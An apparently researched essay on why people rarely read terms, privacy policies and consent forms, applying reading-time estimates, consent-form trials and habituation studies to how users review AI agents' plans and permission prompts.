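They may have been embarrassed, or may have forgotten what they did when they joined Facebook years earlier. Several said people "should" read the terms, which suggests they were partly describing how they would like to behave.

*Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (Kang and McCosker, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of American adults said they frequently click "agree" without reading privacy policies, and another 22% said they sometimes do. The remaining fifth or so said they rarely or never do, or gave some other answer. The true share of regular readers is probably much smaller, given how the NameDrop participants described themselves.

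The latest behavioural evidence concerns cookie banners, the notices for accepting or refusing tracking by a website. In a field experiment for *Designing Consent*, Lin (2026) randomised the banners people saw. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design didn't push them to, and hiding some options behind extra clicks strongly affected what they chose. Lin didn't measure whether people read the banners, but the effect of hiding options means that many people's choices depended on more than what they were asked to accept.

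### The reasons people give

Whether people are as unlikely to read plans as terms depends on why they skip terms. In *Blind Consent?*, Plaut and Bartlett (2011) asked 182 American undergraduates how they usually dealt with click-through agreements and why. About 80% didn't read them, and at most scrolled through or glanced at the headings.

The non-readers gave their reasons in their own words, and many gave more than one. Nearly a third said the agreements were too long or took too much time. About 30% said the agreements all say the same thing. Almost a fifth said they had no choice but to accept, and similar numbers said the terms were irrelevant to them or that they didn't care. Around 13% mentioned the seller's reputation.

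Very few said that they couldn't understand the agreements, and virtually none said that the terms were unenforceable. This counts against the idea that people skip terms mainly because they trust the courts to strike out anything outrageous, but it doesn't rule it out. When asked directly how likely a court was to enforce such an agreement against them, non-readers put the chance at 56% on average, and readers at 75%. A vague sense that the terms might not be enforced could make people less inclined to read them, even if it isn't the first reason they think of.

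Students who enjoyed hard thinking were no more likely to read the terms, and neither were those who scored highly for paying attention to the present moment. Reading also had no clear relationship with how often the students came across such agreements. This is slight evidence against the view that repeated exposure makes people less likely to read them, but nearly all the students saw these agreements often, so there were few with less exposure to compare them with.

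People don't always know why they do things, so Plaut and Bartlett ran a second experiment to see whether changing these beliefs would change behaviour. They built a mock music website and asked 257 other students to register, supposedly to test how easy it was to use. Before the terms appeared, each student saw one of six notes. One was neutral, and the others either challenged a common belief about such agreements or named a reputable company behind the site.

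The note saying that these terms differed from those of other sites had the largest effect. Students who saw it before the full-length agreement spent about 62 seconds longer on the text than those who saw the neutral note. A note saying that they could change the terms added about 24 seconds, and one saying that the terms were relevant to them added about 14. Telling students that most people read the terms, or that Google was behind the site, made no reliable difference.

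The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers also varied the length of the agreement, which left only about twenty of the 240 students they analysed in each of twelve conditions. It is also unclear how far the students believed the notes. Still, the results fit the reasons the first group gave. Some people skip terms because they think they already know roughly what is in them, and will look at them for longer if they have reason to think otherwise.

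The students also behaved differently when they could change the terms. Thirteen rejected the agreement, and none of them had been offered the chance to modify it. All thirteen said they had read it, and several objected to the site sharing their personal information. Nine of the students who could modify the terms did so, and five of those nine stopped the site from sharing their data, even though it charged for changes. Users of AI agents can usually edit a plan for free, and each plan is at least partly new, so two common reasons for skipping terms should be weaker for plans.

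The length of an agreement is a harder obstacle to overcome. The notes led students to spend longer on the full-length agreement but only slightly improved their understanding of it. Students who saw the full-length version scored 57% on a quiz about the terms, compared with about 43% expected from guessing.

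## How long reading would take

Length was the most common reason students gave Plaut and Bartlett for skipping agreements, and estimates of reading time support this explanation. In 2008, an American who read the privacy policy of every website they visited would have needed about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. People then spent about 72 minutes a day online.

That estimate comes from *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008). American regulators were counting on consumers to read the policies and favour the sites that protected them best, and McDonald and Cranor wanted to know how much time that would take.

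### The 2008 estimate

They began by counting the words in the policies of 75 popular websites. The shortest had 144 words, the longest 7,669, and the median 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high-school education, the median policy takes about ten minutes to read.

The number of sites was harder to find, because the ratings company Nielsen counted the different sites people visited in a week or a month but not in a year. In March 2008 the averages were 66 sites at work and 119 at home. McDonald and Cranor took 14 of these to be the same sites and split them evenly, which left 59 and 112. They then multiplied by twelve and took off about a third for work and a quarter for home, because people go back to many of the same sites:

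- at work, 59 × 12 × 0.66 ≈ 467 sites a year;
- at home, 112 × 12 × 0.74 ≈ 995 sites a year;
- in total, 1,462 sites × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours.

Shorter policies and fewer sites bring the total down to 181 hours, and longer policies and more sites raise it to 304.

Skimming would take 154 hours. McDonald and Cranor measured skimming by timing people as they looked for one fact, the company's street address, which was always in the last few lines of the policy. This took 6.3 minutes on average across the policies they tested.

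"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" prices the 244 hours a year each person would spend reading, based on the average American wage of $17.93 an hour. It values an hour at work at twice that wage, because employers also pay overheads, and an hour at home at a quarter of it, roughly what people's choices suggest their leisure is worth to them. Reading policies would then cost each person $2,791 a year at work and $743 at home, or $3,534 in total. For 221 million Americans online, that comes to $781 billion a year. By comparison, American online advertising was worth about $21 billion in 2007.

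The $781 billion estimate is less certain than the 244 hours. Reading at work accounts for nearly four-fifths of the cost but less than a third of the time. If people did all the reading at home, the same hours would cost about $240 billion.

The paper's closing discussion mistakenly gives the annual time as 201 hours, while the figure in the table is 244. The 201 may be left over from an earlier draft, since the $3,534 in the same sentence follows from the 244 hours.

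The number of sites is the weakest input. Nielsen's average for all users, at home and work combined, was 105 sites a month, but McDonald and Cranor's method in effect uses 171. With 105, the same method gives 830 to 930 sites and 140 to 155 hours of reading a year, which is still far more than anyone spends.

### Checking a text takes longer than reading it

In the same paper, McDonald and Cranor also measured how long people take to answer questions about a policy, which is more useful for thinking about AI plans. They gave 212 people one of six privacy policies and asked five multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether the company could put them on a marketing list. After they excluded 44 people with implausible times, the median was between 18 and 26 minutes, depending on the policy. For three policies of about 2,500 words, it was 23 or 24 minutes, more than twice as long as it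 takes to read one from start to finish.

The length of the policy made surprisingly little difference to how long people took to answer the questions. The shortest of the six had 928 words and takes less than four minutes to read, but people still needed at least 18 minutes for the questions. The longest had 6,329 words and takes 25 minutes to read, and the questions took at most 26 minutes. Presumably people spend most of the time working out where an answer might be and checking that it is the right one, and a shorter text doesn't make that much faster.

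At these speeds, checking all 1,462 policies would take about 570 hours a year. McDonald and Cranor didn't use this as their main estimate because they could have made it as large as they liked by adding questions. People also spent between a third and a half of their time on the first question, so someone who checked policies regularly would probably get quicker.

Reading a plan is different from checking it, even when the plan is short. The choir treasurer can read the agent's seven steps in twenty seconds, but has to open the fee records to find out whom step 2 removes.

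### Newer estimates

Privacy policies have grown a lot since 2008. Wagner (2022) collected more than 50,000 different policy texts from 1996 to 2021 for *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*. The average length was 1,146 words in 2000, 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021. New privacy laws added to the length when they took effect in the European Union in 2018 and in California in 2020.

A policy of 4,191 words takes 17 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Wagner kept that speed and the figure of 1,462 sites from the 2008 estimate, and got a total of more than 400 hours a year. Nobody seems to have updated the number of sites. Wagner's larger sample of sites gives 190 hours for 2008, so the reading time more than doubled in thirteen years, entirely because the policies got longer.

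More recent studies don't show another doubling. *A BERT-based Empirical Study of Privacy Policies' Compliance with GDPR* (2024) found that the policies of 5G mobile network operators averaged about 4,085 words. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a mean of 3,346 words and a median of 2,901 for AI companies' policies up to August 2025. They call these policies long compared with the 2019 mean of 2,178 words for general software, but Wagner's average for mostly popular websites is higher. The AI companies also publish privacy information outside their policies. Anthropic, for example, had 24 help articles on privacy.

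For *The cost of managing your privacy*, a report for Australia's Consumer Policy Research Centre, Gupta and Campbell (2024) had nine people record the privacy policy of every site and app they used over 24 hours. The policies came to about 200,000 words per person on average, which would take 14 hours to read.

That average depends heavily on a few very long policies. Microsoft's alone had 90,119 words, and a site that someone visited on two devices counted twice. The mean length was 13,323 words, more than the fifth-longest policy on the list, probably because participants logged the longest ones repeatedly. Multiplying the 14 hours by 365 would overstate the yearly total, since people use many of the same sites the next day.

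The Australian consumer group CHOICE counted only the policies that a person has agreed to at any one time. It put the average at 116 policies totaling 467,000 words, or about 31 hours of reading.

| Estimate | Policies counted | Average words per policy | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Cranor | 1,462 sites in a year | 2,514 (median) | 244 hours |
| Wagner | The same 1,462 sites | 4,191 | Over 400 hours |
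| Gupta and Campbell | Sites and apps used in one day | 13,323 | 14 hours |
| CHOICE | 116 policies agreed to | About 4,000 | 31 hours |

CHOICE's policies are about as long as Wagner's, but its total reading time is a thirteenth of Wagner's because it counts 116 policies instead of 1,462. Wagner's count makes sense if browsing a site means agreeing to its policy, as companies that use browsewrap maintain. CHOICE's count is closer to the number of agreements people would recognise as theirs. A determined person could do its 31 hours of reading once, in a tedious working week.

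The estimates also assume that people read each policy only once a year. Wagner found that from 2005 to 2017 about 20% of sites changed at least one sentence of their policy each month, an average of 2.4 changes per site each year. Rereading the whole policy after every change could more than triple the total, though a list of the changes would make most of them quick to check. People who wanted to choose the site with the best policy would also have to read the policies of competing sites, which McDonald and Cranor think might double the time.

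Reading would also take less time where one policy covers several services, as Meta's does for Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Tao and colleagues found that AI companies seem to copy and adapt clauses from each other, so an experienced reader could skim the familiar parts. But readers would save the most time by not trying to read everything.

### When reading is worth the time

A person who wants to spend time sensibly should read a text only if

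p × L > c

where p is the chance of finding something they would act on, L is the loss they would avoid by acting, and c is the cost of reading.

In a small pilot study that McDonald and Cranor mention, some people thought their only serious risk online was losing up to $50 to credit card fraud. For them, a year of reading policies would cost far more than it could save. The rule also applies to a single policy. Ten minutes at home costs about 75 cents on McDonald and Cranor's figures, so reading is worthwhile if it has more than a 1.5% chance of preventing a $50 loss. Ten minutes at work costs about $6, so the chance would have to be more than 12%. For most policies, the chance is probably below both figures. But McDonald and Cranor suspect that people who worry only about card fraud don't understand the other risks to their privacy, in which case they are underestimating how much they could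 lose.

Here p is the chance that the text contains something harmful, that the reader notices it, and that the reader can do something about it. An employee who has to accept the company's software gains nothing by reading the terms, however bad they are. Careless reading also lowers p, so people who expect to skim have less reason to start.

The rule can justify reading the terms of a loan and skipping those of a recipe site, or reading only the paragraph about fees. Hardly any of the shoppers in Bakos and colleagues' logs opened a licence, which would be sensible if p were tiny. But people who never read the terms have no good way to find out p, because they learn about a bad clause only if it hurts them or makes the news.

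The time it takes to act on a policy also matters, and companies and governments can change it. Gupta and Campbell's Australian participants took about two minutes per site to find and adjust their privacy settings. Their one European participant took 3.1 seconds, probably because European sites tend to offer a button that rejects all cookies.

Design can also change how long people read, within limits. In a randomised experiment, *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) compared several ways of presenting a privacy policy. The median reader spent 10 seconds on the policy in one group and 55 seconds in another group that saw a more structured design. At 250 words a minute, 55 seconds is enough for about 230 words.

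### The same arithmetic for plans

Suppose a programmer approves 20 AI plans a day, each 800 words long. Reading all 16,000 words would take 64 minutes a day, or about 245 hours over 230 working days. That happens to be almost exactly the 2008 total for privacy policies.

The figure of 800 words is close to the mean length of real plans in one study. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 software projects for plans that programmers had saved with their code, and found 85. The plans ranged from 116 to 5,227 words, with a mean of 876. The sample is narrow, since 66 of the 85 came from one project and one person contributed 64 of those.

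A much larger set of figures comes from the source code of Claude Code. Anthropic accidentally leaked the code in March 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). A programmer's comment in a copy posted online as *source dump of claude code* summarizes the lengths of what appear to be 26.3 million plans from the two weeks to 2 March. The median was 4,906 characters and the mean 6,207, or about 820 and 1,030 words at six characters a word, including the space. One in ten plans was over 11,617 characters, or about 1,900 words. The mean is the better guide to total reading time because it takes account of the long plans.

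According to the same comment, users rejected 20% of plans shorter than 2,000 characters and 50% of those longer than 20,000, so they don't approve long plans automatically. They may reject longer plans more often because those plans are for harder tasks, where the agent makes more mistakes, or because the plans are too long to read.

The number of plans a day is still a guess. Companies have been able to track their employees' use of plan mode in GitHub's coding assistant since March 2026, but GitHub's announcement, *Copilot metrics now includes plan mode* (2026), gives no usage figures. Twenty a day is probably high for most people. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, or four hours a day over a five-day week, so 20 plans would mean one every twelve minutes. Reading five 800-word plans a day would take only 16 minutes. These figures leave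 out permission prompts, which Anthropic estimates can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

These times cover only reading, and checking a plan takes longer, as checking the privacy policies did. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, asked 16 people with software development experience to revise two plans until an agent could carry them out reliably. The plans were for new features in a bookmark manager, such as a way to restore deleted bookmarks. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 8.2 minutes in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and 18 minutes with Waypoint, a tool that marks the agent's assumptions and lets people comment on each part of a plan. Participants asked for the same number of revisions either way, 21 in total, so the extra time didn't come from more rounds of changes.

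| Basis | Minutes per plan | 20 plans a day | 230 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 800 words | 3.2 | 64 minutes | 245 hours |
| Abubakar and colleagues: 876 words | 3.5 | 70 minutes | 269 hours |
| Leaked comment: about 1,030 words | 4.1 | 83 minutes | 317 hours |
| Felder and colleagues: ordinary plan mode | 8.2 | 164 minutes | 629 hours |
| Felder and colleagues: Waypoint | 18.0 | 360 minutes | 1,380 hours |

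The last two rows include time the agent spent revising the plan, when the person may have been free to do something else. The participants were also new to the software and knew researchers were recording them, so they may have taken longer than they would at work. Even so, nobody could review 20 plans of this size with Waypoint in the four hours a day that the average user spends in Claude Code. Reviewing five a day would take an hour and a half.

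Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with software, and six described skimming AI plans, limiting the time they spent on them, or letting them through. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Another read one page at most.

By the rule above, this can be sensible. Several interviewees had accepted plans they didn't fully understand because they could undo the work or expected to check the result, both of which reduce the loss from a bad plan. But the person who read one page at most said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes. If reading an 800-word plan takes 3.2 minutes and a missed problem wastes 30, reading every plan saves time overall as long as it prevents such a problem in more than about one plan in nine.

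The treasurer's case is much clearer, because the choir may not be able to undo the deletion. Suppose losing the records would cost the choir £500 in unpaid fees, and the treasurer's time is worth £15 an hour. Twenty seconds of reading costs about 8p, which is worth it if it saves the records at least once in 6,000 plans. Five minutes of checking the fee records costs £1.25, which is worth it if it saves them at least once in 400.

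## Consent when there is too much information

These calculations assume that someone who takes the time to read the text will understand it, but even a willing reader can fail to understand a long text. In information overload, extra information makes a decision worse because the person can't process it all. People stop reading when it takes too long, but an overloaded person continues and ends up knowing less, or choosing worse, than they would have with a shorter text.

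If a treasurer misses the last step of a forty-step plan, an observer can't easily tell whether they gave up at step thirty or read all forty and lost track. Expecting to be overloaded can also stop people from starting to read. In the NameDrop study, students who felt overloaded by information were less likely to read terms. To separate the effect of overload from that of not reading, an experiment has to give some people a long version and others a short one, get both groups to read, and ask them the same questions.

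Medical researchers have come closest to doing this, because their consent forms keep getting longer. In *Consent Forms in Context*, published by SOCRA, a society for clinical research staff, an ethics board member with 20 years' experience writes that nobody can process so much information in the time available, even when it is in plain language.

### Consent forms from aspirin to HIV

In an early experiment, Epstein and Lasagna (1969) asked 66 people, nearly all of them women who worked at a hospital or medical school, whether they would take "acetylhydroxybenzoate" or a placebo for their next headache. Some read a short description of the drug and its dangers, and others read a longer one. The longer the description, the less people understood and the fewer volunteered. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, report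 comprehension scores for 44 of the participants, with 67% for the shorter description and 45% for the longer one.

Among those given the longer form, five missed that the drug could kill. Two volunteered even though they had a condition that made the drug unsafe for them, which was clearly a worse decision.

When Epstein and Lasagna revealed that the drug was aspirin, 20 of the 21 people who had refused it said they would go on taking aspirin. The long list of dangers may have frightened them out of a sensible choice. But it is also reasonable to refuse an unfamiliar drug that might kill you when all you have is a headache, and to trust one you have taken for years. So the length of the form changed their decisions, but not necessarily for the worse. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* cites a 1998 review of 14 studies, which also found that people given more information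 and more time to think tended to consent less often.

Later experiments have had weaker results. Nishimura and colleagues collected 22 randomised tests of rewritten consent forms, and only nine found a significant gain in understanding. In eight of those nine, people only imagined deciding about a study. Seven of the 22 tests took place within a real study, and only one of these found a gain. That test had new mothers opt out of the study instead of opting in, and did not simplify the form. When Nishimura and colleagues pooled the tests that they could combine, they got a very large average gain of 1.73 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with so many null results.

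The largest test came four years later, within START, an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 77 clinics to a standard form of 5,927 words and 77 to a concise form of 1,821 words, which had tables, simpler sentences and less repetition. They assigned whole clinics so that staff wouldn't have to switch between forms. After signing, 4,229 people answered 16 questions about the trial.

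The form made no difference to the median score, which was 13 out of 16 in both groups. On the most important question, 82.0% of people with the standard form and 80.2% of those with the concise one knew that the researchers would decide at random who started treatment early. After adjustment for differences between clinics, the concise form was 0.75 percentage points ahead, with a margin of error from about 4 points worse to 5 points better. Fewer people called the concise form too long (10.7%, against 19.2% for the standard one), but those given it were no more satisfied with the process.

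If 5,927 words had overloaded people, those who got a third as many should have done better. But staff also explained the trial in person, which usually took an hour or more at nearly half of the clinics, and a good explanation could have made up for the shortcomings of either form. The concise form's language was also only about one school grade easier. And since everyone in the comparison had signed, it can't show whether a shorter form would have changed anyone's decision.

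Smaller studies suggest the same. Stunkel, Benson and McLellan gave 138 volunteers either a drug company's standard consent form or a concise one, and the two groups understood about equally well. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study by Krishnamurti and Argo, who asked potential participants what they wanted to know and cut everything else. Their forms were 86% shorter, and people understood them just as well. Most of the text they cut apparently neither helped readers nor hindered them much.

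Some of the more successful methods added information. In one trial that Nishimura and colleagues list, 230 cancer patients received the usual explanation, and some also got a phone call from a nurse. The call raised their scores from 66% to 83%. At the START clinics that always posted the form to people before their visit, 86.0% of people knew that treatment was assigned at random, compared with 77.9% elsewhere. Those clinics may have been better in other ways, and the gap shrank to about six points after adjustment. Still, people seem able to take in a lot of information if they have time, or someone to ask.

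### When a form is too short

The START trial couldn't separate the effect of the consent form from that of the conversation. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) tested forms without a conversation in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*. They gave 334 American adults one of three forms online and asked them to imagine joining a trial of a stroke-prevention drug. The long form came from a real trial. The other two used much simpler language, and the short one followed a summary template drafted by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each page had a timer to encourage reading, and participants couldn't return to earlier pages.

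| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score on 14 questions | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Likely to join the trial | 29.1% | 18.7% | 18.5% |

Readers of the medium form scored highest, and readers of the short form scored no better overall than readers of the long one. Information overload could explain the gap between the long and medium forms, but so could the medium form's easier words, tables and timelines. The medium and short forms were more alike in style, and readers of the medium form, which was 2,500 words longer, scored ten points higher. The short form presumably omitted or only briefly covered some of the material being tested. More of its readers also wanted to know more about the trial's procedures.

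People given the long form were more willing to join, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Epstein and Lasagna found the opposite.

Over 93% of readers said they felt well informed, whichever form they read, but more than two-thirds of those with the long form couldn't name the most common risk. People who are overloaded may not realise it, so a company would learn very little by asking users whether they understood a plan.

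### Shorter and simpler notices

Privacy notices are a harder test, because people have less reason to care about them than about a medical trial. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested the usual advice on how to write these notices. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, they built a fake online survey that claimed to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases and asked people about risky sexual behaviour. Each person saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy. Some versions followed common recommendations, such as clear titles, concrete examples and an easy-to-read font. Ben-Shahar and Chilton also tested a warning box that listed only the practices people would least expect.

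Simplifying the notice had little or no effect on what people understood, what they expected the company to do with their data, or how much they revealed about their sex lives. The results don't show how many people read the notice, and a clearer notice can't help people who skip it.

The UK's Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy, had better results with a shop selling T-shirts. In the first of the six experiments in its *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), 1,812 people saw a checkout page and then answered eight questions about the terms. With only a link to the terms, they got about 3.4 right on average. The average was 4.3 with the full text in a scrolling box, 4.5 with four key terms shown with icons, and 4.6 with the same four terms presented as questions and answers.

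The summaries didn't affect how many people opened the full terms. They improved understanding, mostly of the four terms they displayed, on which scores rose by about 81%. They had no significant effect on whether people trusted the shop or wanted to buy from it. The experiment couldn't measure refusals, because everyone had to tick the box to continue.

The shoppers also knew they would be asked questions and earned about 10p for each right answer. That probably explains much of the contrast with Ben-Shahar and Chilton's study, whose participants thought they were filling in a health survey. A summary can help people who want to know what the terms say, but it doesn't motivate people to find out. The team cites a 2016 study by Elshout and colleagues for the European Commission as earlier evidence that better presentation can improve understanding.

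The experiment in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* compared what people understood with what they decided. It asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. They all had to scroll through the same privacy policy, in one of six designs, and then take a six-question quiz, which they needed five right answers to pass.

| Design | Average score | Passed first time | Found the process a burden |
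|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 52% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Key points highlighted | 54% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Highlights and plain-language explanations | 54% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Plain text, then a recap in seven slides | 60% | 41.7% | 31.2% |
| Highlights, one section per page | 63% | 30.6% | 24.5% |
| Highlights and explanations, one section per page | 52% | 14.5% | 43.6% |

The designs in the last two rows differ mainly in the explanations, which were meant to make the policy easier but went with a lower score. This would fit overload, since the explanations gave parents more to read. But it is weak evidence, because the difference between those two designs could be due to chance, and the explanations made no difference when the policy was on a single page. The only two designs that differed reliably from each other were the slide recap and the sections with explanations.

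In three of the designs, including both with explanations, parents who failed could review the material and retake the quiz. About a third of those who had the sections with explanations then passed, a higher share than in the other two. The explanations may have been more useful once parents knew which questions they had got wrong.

The other three designs let parents consent whatever their score. Of the 110 who failed, 107 consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed, so understanding the policy made no visible difference to the decision. This is weaker evidence of nominal consent than it looks, because the researchers added nothing objectionable to the policy, and it may have contained nothing that a well-informed parent would refuse.

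### The transparency paradox

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that no single notice can solve this problem. People won't read or won't understand a notice that describes every use of their data, with all the conditions and exceptions, but a notice short enough to read leaves out details that would have mattered to them. She calls this the transparency paradox. For example, the notice "we share some data with partners" is easy to read but omits the fact that one of the partners is an insurer. The full version would include that fact, but buried in a long text.

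Hintze's *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* argues that the icons, standard short forms and food-style labels many people have proposed cannot replace a full description of what data an organisation collects and what it does with that data. But long texts don't always provide that description. Kang and McCosker found that the terms of 13 social media platforms were full of non-committal language and disclosed little about how long the companies keep data or whom they share it with. Users could spend the time to read all of those terms and still not learn these details.

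Designers reply that a notice can be divided into parts and shown to different people at different times. A layered notice puts the main points first and the detail behind them. A just-in-time notice appears when it becomes relevant. Florian Schaub's *Nobody reads privacy policies* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2017) gives the example of a website whose casual visitors need to know only how it handles their browsing data. If they later sign up for a newsletter, a second short notice can cover email addresses and offer a choice about sharing them. Phones already do something similar when an app asks for the user's location.

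Schaub would also leave out whatever people already expect. Owners of fitness trackers know that the device counts their steps, but many don't expect the company to share the data with others, so the notice should focus on that. If the designer can predict what will surprise people, a short notice can include the detail that matters, and the paradox becomes much less of a problem.

The T-shirt experiment is fairly good evidence for layering. The summaries greatly improved understanding of the terms they displayed, and people did no worse on the terms left behind the link. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019) built its guide for businesses around the more modest aim of making people aware of important terms with little effort, even if they don't always read the whole text.

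Other evidence is less favourable. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's warning box followed Schaub's advice about surprises almost exactly but didn't change what people disclosed. The eye-tracking comparison of collapsible sections found no consistent gain in understanding. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which people who got a short summary as well as a standard consent form routinely ignored the form. If that is typical, most people have agreed only to the top layer, and the lower layers are mainly a record for lawyers and regulators.

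Just-in-time notices avoid that problem by showing only a little at a time, but they interrupt people more often, which has its own effect on attention.

### Summaries written by AI

AI systems can now summarise any policy in seconds and answer questions about it, which removes most of the work of producing a layered notice. Researchers have built several tools for this but have barely tested whether they improve consent. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026) describes a tool designed for Android users with limited literacy and identifies the lack of testing as a gap in the field.

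Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) ran one of the few user studies, *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*. They built a browser extension that gives an overview of each site's policy and a chat for further questions, and 22 people tried it. The tool made participants more aware of privacy issues, but they had trouble deciding whether to trust it. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more they understood or whether they would have refused anything as a result.

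The nearest thing to a randomised test is the slide recap in the experiment with parents, which used slides the researchers designed themselves. Parents who saw the recap had the highest pass rate on the first attempt, at 41.7%, but more than half of them still failed after seeing the key terms twice. The recap's advantage over plain text was not statistically reliable.

The people who build AI summaries are cautious about them. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) warns that its own system may misread legal language or oversimplify subtle practices. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) concludes that gaps in interpretation keep language models from being an authoritative guide to a policy. Models have improved much since then and probably make fewer outright mistakes. But even a perfectly accurate summary would have to leave things out, and the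 model would have to judge what the particular user cares about.

### Long plans and their summaries

Most plans are unlikely to overload a reader through length alone. Nine in ten of the Claude Code plans in the leaked comment were about as long as START's concise form or shorter, and a form three times as long did no worse. Difficult language is a bigger concern. Emanuel and colleagues' medium form was more than twice as long as most plans, but an eleven-year-old could read its words, which is not true of a list of shell commands.

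Reviewing a plan may also be harder than the consent-form experiments suggest. Their questions were mostly about one fact at a time, such as whether a coin toss would decide the treatment. In the choir's plan, the treasurer can see the danger only by connecting steps 2, 6 and 7. A plan with seven steps has 21 pairs of steps to check, and one with forty has 780, so a plan that is still short enough to read could have too many connections to check.

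Agents can summarise their plans, and the T-shirt experiment suggests that users would understand a summary better than the plan itself. Whether that helps depends on what the summary contains. "Move members to the new mailing service, send fee reminders and close the old account" is accurate and easy to read, but it hides the problem. A summary of about the same length could reveal it: "Remove 14 people who haven't paid, then delete the only list of what they owe."

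Suppose that a user without summaries reads one plan in three, and spots a dangerous step in 70% of the plans they read. They catch about 23% of dangerous plans. Now give them a summary, which they always read. If it mentions the dangerous step, they catch it 90% of the time. If it doesn't, they open the full plan only one time in ten, and again spot the step in 70% of those. Where s is the share of dangerous steps that the summary mentions, they catch

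0.9s + 0.07(1 − s)

of the dangerous plans. If s is 80%, that comes to 73%, and the summary is better than no summary as long as s is above about 20%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why even a mediocre summary could greatly help people who would otherwise read very little. But s will vary with the kind of danger. An agent can easily flag a payment or a deletion, because those are visible in the plan. It is much less likely to flag its own mistakes. If the agent didn't notice while writing the plan that step 2 removes the choir's biggest debtors, it probably won't mention it in the summary either.

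## What repeated requests do to attention

People can leave even a short, honest and clear request unread when they have already approved fifty like it that day. Psychologists call this habituation. People pay less attention to a signal the more often it recurs without consequence. A shorter text may help a reader who is overloaded by one long document, but a habituated reader has seen so many requests that they no longer look at them, even when each would take only a few seconds to read. Splitting a forty-step plan into forty separate approvals would therefore reduce overload but make habituation worse.

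*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from 1970. The first time people see something, their brains form a model of it. When it appears again, the brain automatically compares it with the model and responds less if the two match. Attention partly recovers after a break, because the model fades. It also recovers if the thing changes enough that it no longer matches the model.

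Approval fatigue is a looser term. Someone who clicks "approve" without looking may be habituated or tired, or may have concluded from 200 harmless requests that the next will be harmless too. A redesigned prompt might get a habituated user to look again, and rest would help a tired one, but neither would do much for a user who has decided that reading isn't worth the time.

### Warnings in a brain scanner

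Attention falls almost at once when a request is repeated. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that.

Vance and colleagues extended this to a five-day working week. They scanned fifteen people at the same time each day while the participants rated how serious various warnings were. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, and another twenty changed their appearance, for instance with a red background or a jiggling animation. Each warning appeared four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, some of them new that day. The new pictures gave a baseline for tiredness, because a tired person should respond less even to pictures they have never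 seen.

Responses to the repeated warnings fell within each session and from day to day. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. Warnings whose appearance changed held attention better.

A person whose eyes move a fifth less might still make the right decision, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students visited an app store and installed three apps on their own Android phones, supposedly to rank them. The researchers had secretly built the store, which listed each app's permissions before installation. They told the students never to install an app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing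 data. The students had to pass a quiz on this list before starting, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

At the start, the students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those whose permission screens always looked the same refused only 55%, while those whose screens kept changing refused 76%. The students saw fewer than five screens a day, or about 70 each over the experiment.

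Some students may have stopped refusing because they had installed a forbidden app and nothing bad had happened. But both groups had the same chance to learn this, so it can't easily explain the 21-percentage-point gap between them. The second group still lost 11 points, which could have come from boredom, experience, or getting used to the variety.

More than a third of the screens in this experiment listed a forbidden permission, so the students had regular practice at refusing. People who use AI agents presumably see dangerous requests far less often.

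### Old habits and new requests

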